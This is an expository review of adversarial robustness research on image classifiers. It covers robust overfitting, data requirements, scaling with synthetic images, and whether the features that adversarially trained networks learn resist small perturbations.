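Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least get no worse, the longer they train. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks eventually get worse on attacked test data. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, lowering the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This decline is called robust overfitting,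 and unlike catastrophic overfitting, it happens while the training attack still works.

The table gives accuracy under PGD on test images.

| Dataset and limit | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
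| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the network from the point in training where it did best. Rice and colleagues chose that point for a smaller network using 1,000 images held out from training, and came within 0.2 points of the best test result. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance, had a published accuracy of 56.6% under 20-step PGD. Plain PGD training, stopped early, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

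They also tried penalising large weights, masking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images. With training run to the end, none of these beat early stopping. Only adding more data clearly did. With early stopping, 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised accuracy from 53.1% to 59.8%. Wider networks also did better, both at their peak and at the end of training, so the harm comes from training too long, not from having too many parameters.

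### Why longer training hurts

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains robust overfitting as an imbalance between the training step and the attack. At a high learning rate, the network can't memorize the details that the attack changes, and its robustness stays roughly level. A lower learning rate lets it fit finer details, so it memorizes the attacked training images.

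Suppose the attack adds a faint pattern typical of dogs in the dataset to a training photograph of a cat. Before the learning rate falls, the network classifies the altered photograph as a dog. Afterwards it learns to classify it as a cat, and so associates a dog pattern with cats. An attacker can then add the same pattern to a new photograph of a dog and get it classified as a cat. This is easier than before, when the attacker had to add a pattern from some other class.

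Wang and colleagues tested the first half of this account by saving attacked training images that the network got wrong early on. Later versions of the network still got more than three quarters of them wrong when the learning rate stayed constant, but got most of them right when it was reduced. If the second half is right, the more training cats were mistaken for dogs before the reduction, the more test dogs should be mistaken for cats after it. The correlation between these two kinds of error grew steadily after the reduction and was close to zero without one.

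Robust overfitting was worst at a training epsilon of about 10/255 and became milder at larger values. Wang and colleagues largely prevented it by reducing the learning rate less or by strengthening the attack after the reduction. Some reduction is still needed, because robust accuracy peaks just after it. Rice and colleagues found that smoother schedules reached a lower peak robust accuracy and still led to overfitting.

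Dong and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the labels instead. Training pushes the model toward full confidence in the original label at every attacked point, even when the image was already close to another class and the attacked version should be classified with less certainty. Discouraging overconfident predictions removed most of the overfitting in their experiments. Wang and colleagues object that memorizing labels can't explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. Both remedies work, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right. But Wang and colleagues also made a more specific prediction, that errors between pairs of classes would be reversed, and those errors did appear.

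Memorizing attacked examples isn't always harmful. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. In their model, one patch contains a signal $\mu$ that identifies the class and the others contain noise. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, training brings the robust loss on the training data close to zero, while the error on new attacked inputs is at most

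$$\exp\!\Big(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \big(1 - \tau/\lVert\mu\rVert_2\big)^2\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, $\tau$ is the limit on each patch's perturbation and $C$ is a constant. The bound weakens as $\tau$ approaches the length of the signal. So whether a perfect fit carries over to new examples depends on the data as well as the training method.

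### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. They proved this for two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite means, $\theta$ and $-\theta$, in $d$ dimensions.

Suppose the data has 10,000 features, each with a mean of $+1$ or $-1$ and a standard deviation of 5. All the signs flip between the two classes, and the learner doesn't know them in advance. It takes a few examples, multiplies each by its label, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The average margin in favor of the correct label is about 10,000, however many examples the learner uses. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 can reduce that margin by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights.

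| Examples averaged | Reduction by the attacker | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 4 | 10,800 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 16 | 6,500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A classifier trained on one example has weights that are mostly noise. This noise largely cancels out on a new input, so the classifier is still accurate. But an attacker can perturb every feature against the sign of its weight, which makes the effects of the noise add up. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a feature. The attack fails when $\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is well below 1, which requires $n$ to be larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy if $\sigma$ is at most on the order of $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features. At that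 upper limit, robustness takes about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half. With so few examples, the best available estimate of $\theta$ has entries small enough that the attacker can subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. A learner that has seen only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart. Unlike in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that is both accurate and robust does exist here, but there are too few examples to find it.

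The theorem gives no figure for real photographs, and the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. If every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any shift below 1, and one example is again enough for robust learning. Adversarially trained networks learn similar thresholds by themselves on MNIST, and building thresholds into the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. Doing the same on CIFAR-10 made no significant difference. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

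### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very little data, adversarial training can make a model less robust than ordinary training does. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied attacks that remove information about an object's class without changing the class, such as covering part of the object or putting it in shadow.

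In their linear model, one feature equals $+r/2$ or $-r/2$ depending on the label, and all the others are noise. The attacker can change only the informative feature, by less than $r/2$. When there are fewer examples than noise features, the noise alone is enough to tell the training examples apart. Training on attacked examples makes the informative feature look weaker, so the classifier relies more on the noise. Its robust error is

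$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}})(r/2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{te}})}{\gamma\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{te}}$ are the limits in training and testing, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\gamma$ measures how well the noise separates the training examples. With 1,000 features, 50 examples, $r/2$ at 6 and $\sigma$ at 1, $\gamma$ is about 4.5. If the attacker can shift the feature by 4, the robust error is about 0.4% after ordinary training and 19% after training against shifts of 4.

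Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect on images. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy with more than about 200 training images but reduced it with fewer. In the smaller training sets, it slightly reduced how often the attack changed a network's prediction, but the networks made many more mistakes on unaltered images. CIFAR-10 classifiers attacked with 2-by-2 black squares showed the same shift from harm to benefit as the training set grew.

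These attacks are visible and target the object, unlike faint noise spread over a whole image. The result is therefore a reason for caution with small datasets, but it isn't evidence against the standard CIFAR-10 results, which use all 50,000 training images.

### Synthetic images and a scaling study

If a shortage of training data limits robustness on new examples, image generators can make more. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can generate millions of new ones, so this method doesn't require any more real photographs.

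Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. Seven generator settings gave images of different quality, measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. With rare exceptions, the networks saw each image only once. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted formulas to the test loss under attack, such as

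$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. The fit also predicted the results for two generator settings that they had left out.

According to the formula, $N$ and $D$ should increase at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. By that standard, the previous record network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest network, which now leads RobustBench, reached 73.71%. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

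The fitted curves level off near 90%, even for synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. The record network used a little over $10^{21}$. The prediction therefore extends about a billion times beyond the largest training run, and it assumes an image generator that doesn't exist. It is good evidence that scaling up the present method is impractical, but weaker evidence of exactly where the curves level off.

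### The human test

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could do better than their best network on the attacked images it got wrong. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked versions of those images. The three people then classified the originals, and their average accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked versions.

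Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. It falls short of 100% because some attacked images no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence, which left 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class. Most of the others showed no clear object.

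Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network's figure is slightly too high because nobody looked for invalid images among those the network got right.

Only three people rated the images, all from the research team, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than the raters. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. As networks become more robust, attacks within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 may therefore produce a larger share of images whose labels are wrong.

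### Results in 2025 and 2026

The RobustBench ranking has hardly changed since 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it at 8/255, the newest from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. The second-ranked entry is the same network with an operation added after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it below the original because an attack that accounts for the operation reduces its accuracy to 73.10%.

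Newer results therefore have to come from papers. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used a diffusion model to make images. While training their classifier on attacked images, they also rewarded it for having internal features similar to the diffusion model's. The table compares their results with earlier ones. All the limits are L-infinity, and robust accuracy is the lowest figure reported, nearly always from AutoAttack.

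| Dataset and epsilon | Network | Synthetic images | Unaltered | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson, 2024) | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 transformer (Wu, 2025) | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 with diffusion features (Huang, 2026) | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.66% |
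| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 with diffusion features (Huang, 2026) | 4 million | 76.86% | 55.53% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B with diffusion features (Huang, 2026) | 4 million | 76.30% | 56.42% |

Both ImageNet networks started from DINOv3, a network trained without labels on a large image collection. For ConvNeXt-B, plain adversarial training gave 49.40%. Adding 4 million synthetic images raised this to 54.34%, and the diffusion features added the last two points.

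The same WideResNet-70-16 design, also with 50 million synthetic images, reaches 70.69% on CIFAR-10, 28 points more than on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 real training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. But it also has ten times as many classes to confuse, so we can't attribute the whole difference to a lack of data.

### Where the remaining errors come from

The best CIFAR-10 network fails on 26.3% of test images under attack. Based on the human test, roughly 7 of those percentage points come from invalid images, for which the original label is no longer a fair standard. The other 19 or so are genuine failures on images that people can usually still recognise. The 26.3% includes the 6.3% of test images that the network mislabels even without an attack.

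It is harder to tell how many of the genuine failures come from too little data and how many from too small a network. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a network trained without synthetic images reached 55.27%, while a slightly shallower one trained with a million of them reached 63.35%. Using 20 million and training for much longer added only four more points. The first extra images therefore helped by far the most, as one would expect if 50,000 images are too few for robust learning.

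Network size also affects robust accuracy. RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), each trained with 100 million synthetic images. Their robust accuracy is 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, from the smallest network to the largest.

Model size also made more difference than data in a broader comparison. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on masks, corruptions and style changes that were not limited by an epsilon. Ten times more training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 points lower, and ten times more parameters with a rate about 13 points lower. However, most of the models had no adversarial training, and the larger ones also tended to be trained on more data.

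On CIFAR-10, a shortage of data was the main problem when researchers had only the original images. For the best current networks, data and network size limit each other, and together they contribute about 16 points of the remaining error, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula. Inefficient training may also account for some of that gap. The diffusion features raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% on a network of the same size, without any synthetic images.

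Nobody has made a similar count of invalid images for ImageNet. The ImageNet network with 56.42% accuracy under attack mislabels 23.7% of unaltered images, so more than half of its errors under attack are on images it mislabels even without an attack.

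## Whether the features that survive are invariant to small perturbations

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack changed the label, but a network can keep the right label while its internal response to the image changes a lot. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the patterns that adversarially trained networks rely on and to measure how much a small perturbation can change the response to them.

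### What makes a feature robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

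$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. In the worked example, the strong feature is robust and the weak ones are not.

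This is much weaker than invariance, which would limit how far $f(x+\delta)$ can move from $f(x)$ on every input. A feature whose correlation with the label falls from 1 to 0.2 under attack still counts as robust. The 0.2 can also arise in very different ways. If $y \cdot f(x)$ falls from 1 to 0.2 on every input, the feature's sign never changes, and a classifier that uses the sign withstands every allowed attack. If the attack leaves $y \cdot f(x)$ at 1 on 60% of inputs and moves it to $-1$ on the other 40%, the average is again 0.2, but the classifier has only 60% robust accuracy. A third feature, which no perturbation changes, might have a correlation of only 0.1. It would then have the lowest correlation under attack, although it is the only invariant feature of the three.

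The definition also ignores any movement in the label's favour, however large, and like robust accuracy it covers only the chosen perturbation set $\Delta$.

Non-robust features can also be less meaningful than the definition suggests. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's observation that adding a useless but easily disturbed quantity to a robust feature can produce a non-robust one. The sum still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by perturbing the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept this gap in the definition but argue that their experiments found non-robust features that are informative in themselves.

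### Images rebuilt from a robust network

Their first experiment asked whether robustness can pass from one network to another through the training images alone. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. Then they rebuilt every training image $x$ so that it kept only what this network used. They started from a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to solve

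$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2,$$

where $g$ gives the activations in the network's last layer before the output. The rebuilt image $x_r$ took the label of $x$. Anything left over from the starting image was unrelated to that label, so in principle only the robust network's features could help a classifier.

Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with no attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with images rebuilt from an ordinary network.

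| Training | Unaltered images | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacked images, yet it was far more robust than the control. Starting the reconstruction from random noise instead of another image raised the network's accuracy at epsilon = 0.5 to 29.40%. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, or with Carlini and Wagner's loss, lowered accuracy by no more than two points.

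But even the better version has less than half the robust accuracy of the network it came from. Some of the loss comes from the rebuilt images. At a limit of 0.25, the new network had 77.33% robust accuracy on the rebuilt images it trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on real ones. The first drop shows that the network partly overfitted, and the second shows that the rebuilt images differ from real photographs.

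### Labels that match only the perturbation

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are informative by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class, perturbed the image within an L2 limit of 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then gave it the target label. A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation might now be labelled "cat", so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person.

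A new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary photographs. With random target classes, it labelled 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%.

In a harder version, every image had the label of the class after its own in a fixed order. The visible content then predicted the label perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would mislabel real photographs. The trained network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave only 16.2% the shifted label. It had learned mostly from the perturbations, even though the visible content predicted the training labels equally well.

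The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on the adversarially trained network. The new network classified 5.8% of test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. Perturbations within 0.5 could not add much of the target class's features as the robust network represents them, so the visible content was the best remaining clue to the label. This is good evidence that adversarial training changes which features a network uses, and that an attacker has little control over the new features at the training epsilon.

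### Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

Preetum Nakkiran showed in a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues that some adversarial examples work without adding or removing a useful feature. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network but did not change the predictions of other networks trained the same way. Networks trained on these perturbed images with the target labels learned nothing that helped them classify real photographs. Robustness may therefore depend on more than which features a network learns.

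*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 62.0% of real test images correctly when the training labels were random and 33.4% when they were shifted. With Nakkiran's kind of example, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. The paper calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs" because they exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights rather than patterns in the data.

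Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this. They claim that non-robust features cause adversarial examples, and they don't rule out other causes.

The two kinds of adversarial example also react differently to small random changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes to attacked images as they had used in training. The model still gave ordinary adversarial examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. It gave the non-transferable ones that label only 3.9% of the time and classified 85.7% of them correctly.

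To tell how much a given attack relies on features, Crawford and colleagues train four more networks exactly like the one under attack, but from different random starting weights. Networks trained this way tend to learn the same features of the data, so a perturbation that alters those features should affect all of them. If $\tilde f$ is the four networks' average output, the measure is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{src}}) \,\Vert\, \tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{\mathrm{src},\mathrm{adv}}}.$$

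The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the outputs for the original and attacked images, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for unaltered images of the two classes. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a frog as a ship, and the outputs for real frogs and ships are 0.8 apart on average. If the attack moves the four other networks' output by only 0.04, the score is 0.05 and the example is a bug. If it moves their output by 0.76, the score is 0.95, meaning the attack changed their output almost as much as replacing the frog with a real ship would on average.

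If one network learns a genuine feature that the other four miss, the measure wrongly counts attacks on that feature as bugs. Crawford and colleagues also expect most examples to lie between the two extremes.

### When the features give way

Crawford and colleagues applied the measure to three CIFAR-10 networks. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, and the third had ordinary training on images rebuilt from a robust network. Each cell gives accuracy under a 100-step L-infinity PGD attack, then the share of successful attacks that score below 0.10 and so are mostly bugs.

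| Epsilon | Ordinary training | Rebuilt images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% / 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% / 39.6% | 42.2% / 40.3% | 83.2% / – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% / 14.5% | 9.3% / 30.9% | 78.8% / 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% / 0.2% | 2.0% / 9.6% | 61.6% / 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% / – | 1.7% / – | 14.2% / 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% / 3.5% |

In every column, small perturbations succeed largely through bugs and larger ones through features. This shift is nearly complete at 8/255 for the ordinary network but takes about 32/255 for the adversarially trained one. At 32/255, only 3.5% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network work mostly through bugs, and it has almost no accuracy left. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the corresponding size is about 16/255.

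At these sizes, features fail on nearly every image, and many fail at smaller sizes. Crawford and colleagues also used the gradients of the other four networks to search for the smallest perturbation that fools each network by altering features. On CIFAR-10, the average L-infinity size was 0.013, or about 3/255, for the ordinary network and 0.051, or about 13/255, for the adversarially trained one. The sizes for the adversarially trained network had a standard deviation of about 6/255, so they fell below 8/255 on some images.

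The table shows a similar result. The adversarially trained network classified 87.8% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack at 8/255 changed about 26% of all predictions. A little over a third of these attacks were mostly bugs. The rest, on roughly one test image in six, changed features that the other networks also use. The adversarially trained network's features are therefore about four times harder to change than an ordinary network's, but they aren't invariant even within 8/255.

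A training method can also reduce bugs without making features more robust. Sharpness-aware minimization perturbs the network's weights during training instead of its inputs, and some researchers thought it led networks to learn more robust features. It removed many bugs, raising accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cutting the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the features remained as fragile as before, with the average perturbation needed to alter them unchanged at 0.013. Adversarial training improved both protection against bugs and the robustness of the features.

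### Why robust images don't make a robust network

The table's middle column is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network becomes robust by learning from robust features. At 8/255, ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 2.0% robust accuracy, against 61.6% for adversarial training. The attack pushes images toward a chosen wrong label and is weaker than AutoAttack, so 61.6% is probably somewhat too high. But this overestimate can't explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

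The result is compatible with the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, who used much smaller perturbations. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.7, more than three times their larger limit. At 3/255, where the L2 size is at most about 0.65, the network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast with stronger attacks. A network trained on images rebuilt from an L2-robust classifier had 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Networks trained on images from an L-infinity-robust classifier had only 3.52% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features are not enough to make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability lies in the model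 itself.

If that were right, most of the failures should be bugs, as Crawford and colleagues expected. But they found that more than 90% of successful attacks at 8/255 scored above 0.10, which means the attacks altered features. So they rebuilt the images again, this time from the features of the network trained on the first set. The first set, rebuilt from the adversarially trained network, had resembled the target images. The second set looked like its random starting images, as images rebuilt from an ordinary network do. The network trained on the first set had gone back to using fragile features, although those images were supposed to contain only robust ones.

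Crawford and colleagues infer that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will learn from it. The reconstruction ensures that the rebuilt image gives the robust network the same activations as the original. It doesn't make the next network compute those activations in the same way, or keep them steady when someone perturbs the image. Adversarial training does encourage the network to keep its activations steady, because it tests the network's response to small perturbations of each image at every step.

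### Whether the two kinds of feature are separate

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The texture is easy to alter, but it is a good clue and part of the dog rather than an accident of the dataset.

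To test this, they trained classifiers on mislabelled images like those in the second experiment, so that only non-robust features would be useful. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt from robust networks, which were supposed to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the classifiers could do no better than guess. On CIFAR-10, with random labels, their accuracy was 21% to 23%, about twice the rate of guessing.

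A little robust information might have leaked into the random-label training set, so Springer and colleagues also used the version with shifted labels, where relying on robust features leads to wrong answers. Accuracy on the rebuilt images was 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected by chance but higher than it should be if the classifier could use only misleading features. The result was clearer on the nine-class ImageNet, where accuracy was 22% to 24%, compared with 11% by chance.

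The argument depends on the rebuilt test images being free of separate non-robust patterns, which the results of Crawford and colleagues make doubtful. Springer and colleagues believe the reconstruction preserves fragile parts of robust features, but their test can't distinguish this from the reconstruction adding unrelated fragile patterns to the image.

Their figures also show how much "robust" depends on epsilon. A CIFAR-10 network trained at an L2 limit of 1/2 correctly classified 70.5% of images made from the features of a network trained at 1/4, but only 18.2% of those made from the features of a network trained at 1/16. Evidently the 1/2 network could not use most of what the 1/16 network relied on. On the nine-class ImageNet, the difference was small (49.0% and 46.1%).

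Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are informative in general. They trained networks on images rebuilt from robust or non-robust features, using four methods: learning from labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each method, they divided the resulting classification accuracy by the accuracy achieved with real images. The lowest of the four ratios on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

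The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A pattern that helps to classify new photographs is a real regularity of the data, even if it does not help a network fill in hidden patches. The findings do suggest that non-robust features depend heavily on the training task. In the same tests, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

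### How training changes the features

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to show what happens to sensitivity. Two classes have normally distributed inputs with opposite means, and the classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its estimated variance. Training against L2 perturbations leaves the estimated means correct but inflates the variances. For small epsilon, and after a slight simplification of the problem, a direction with true variance $s$ gets the estimate

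$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with epsilon. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, a direction with variance 0.01 gets an estimate of about 0.137, which cuts its weight by a factor of 14. A direction with variance 1 gets about 1.19 and loses only 16% of its weight. The classifier becomes much less sensitive in the direction where small changes mattered most, but it doesn't ignore that direction.

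Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied a two-layer network whose inputs each combine a few patterns from a large stock. They prove that after ordinary training, many neurons respond to one pattern at full strength and, very faintly, to a mixture of all the others. The weight on each of the other patterns is about $k/d$, where $k$ is the number of patterns in an input and $d$ is the number in the stock. With 25 patterns per input and 10,000 in the stock, this weight is about 0.0025.

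The mixture barely changes a neuron's response to ordinary inputs. An input of length 1 changes the response through the mixture by about 0.0025, because the input contains few patterns. A perturbation of the same length spread over all 10,000 patterns changes it by about 0.25, a hundred times as much. Gradient descent on ordinary inputs builds up the mixture, which correlates slightly with the label, and creates no pressure to remove it. Training on attacked inputs removes it, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification.

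A purified network can ignore any pattern weaker than a threshold. In the example, patterns that are present have a strength of at least $1/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.2, so the threshold can be 0.1. An L2 perturbation of 0.05 can't raise an absent pattern past the threshold, so the network is exactly invariant to that part of the attack. It still responds to changes in the 25 patterns that are present. Together these can move the score by up to $0.05 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.25$, when a typical score is about 1. A linear classifier responds to all 10,000 patterns, so its score could move by 5. The purified network is robust because the perturbation affects only a few of its features.

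Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training on a single-step gradient attack makes this network robust to every perturbation within the training limit. For training on an arbitrary attack, they prove only robustness to that attack, because the network may withstand a weak attack without removing the whole mixture. Their theory therefore doesn't rule out the view that training may defeat only the attack it uses.

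In experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34 and AlexNet, an early image network, adversarial training changed most neurons only slightly. The cosine similarity between a neuron's weights before and after adversarial training was typically above 0.8, even though ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. However, adversarial training started from the ordinary network's weights, which makes small changes more likely.

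A later theory, in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), describes a larger change. It divides each image into patches. A few contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak one that looks like noise. In the paper's simulation, one patch has the strong feature at strength 2, fifteen have the weak one at strength 1, and perturbations have an L-infinity limit of 1.2. Early in training, a feature's growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one. Ordinary training therefore learns mainly the weak feature.

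Adversarial training began the same way in the simulation, with the network reaching perfect ordinary accuracy but zero robust accuracy. It relied on the weak feature, which the attack could cancel completely, so further training on that feature gained nothing. The attack could reduce the strong feature from 2 to no less than 0.8. From about the 150th pass through the data, the network learned this feature and became robust. The surviving feature was still far from invariant, because the attack could remove up to 60% of its strength.

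Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adversarial training mostly cleans up features the network already has, while Li and Li describe a switch from one set of features to another. This difference comes largely from their assumptions about the data. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that the same patterns produce both the robust and the fragile parts of a neuron's response, whereas Li and Li place robust and fragile features in different patches from the start. If Springer and colleagues are right that the two kinds of feature are entangled in real images, Allen-Zhu and Li's model is closer to the truth. Li and Li also prove their result only for a two-layer network and a single-step attack, leaving PGD and deeper networks for later work.

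### Comparing networks with people

Features that resist small perturbations are not necessarily the ones people use. Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested this in 2023 with model metamers, artificial inputs that produce the same activations in a chosen layer of a network as a real image. If the network ignored the same differences people do, people should recognise the metamer as the object in the real image.

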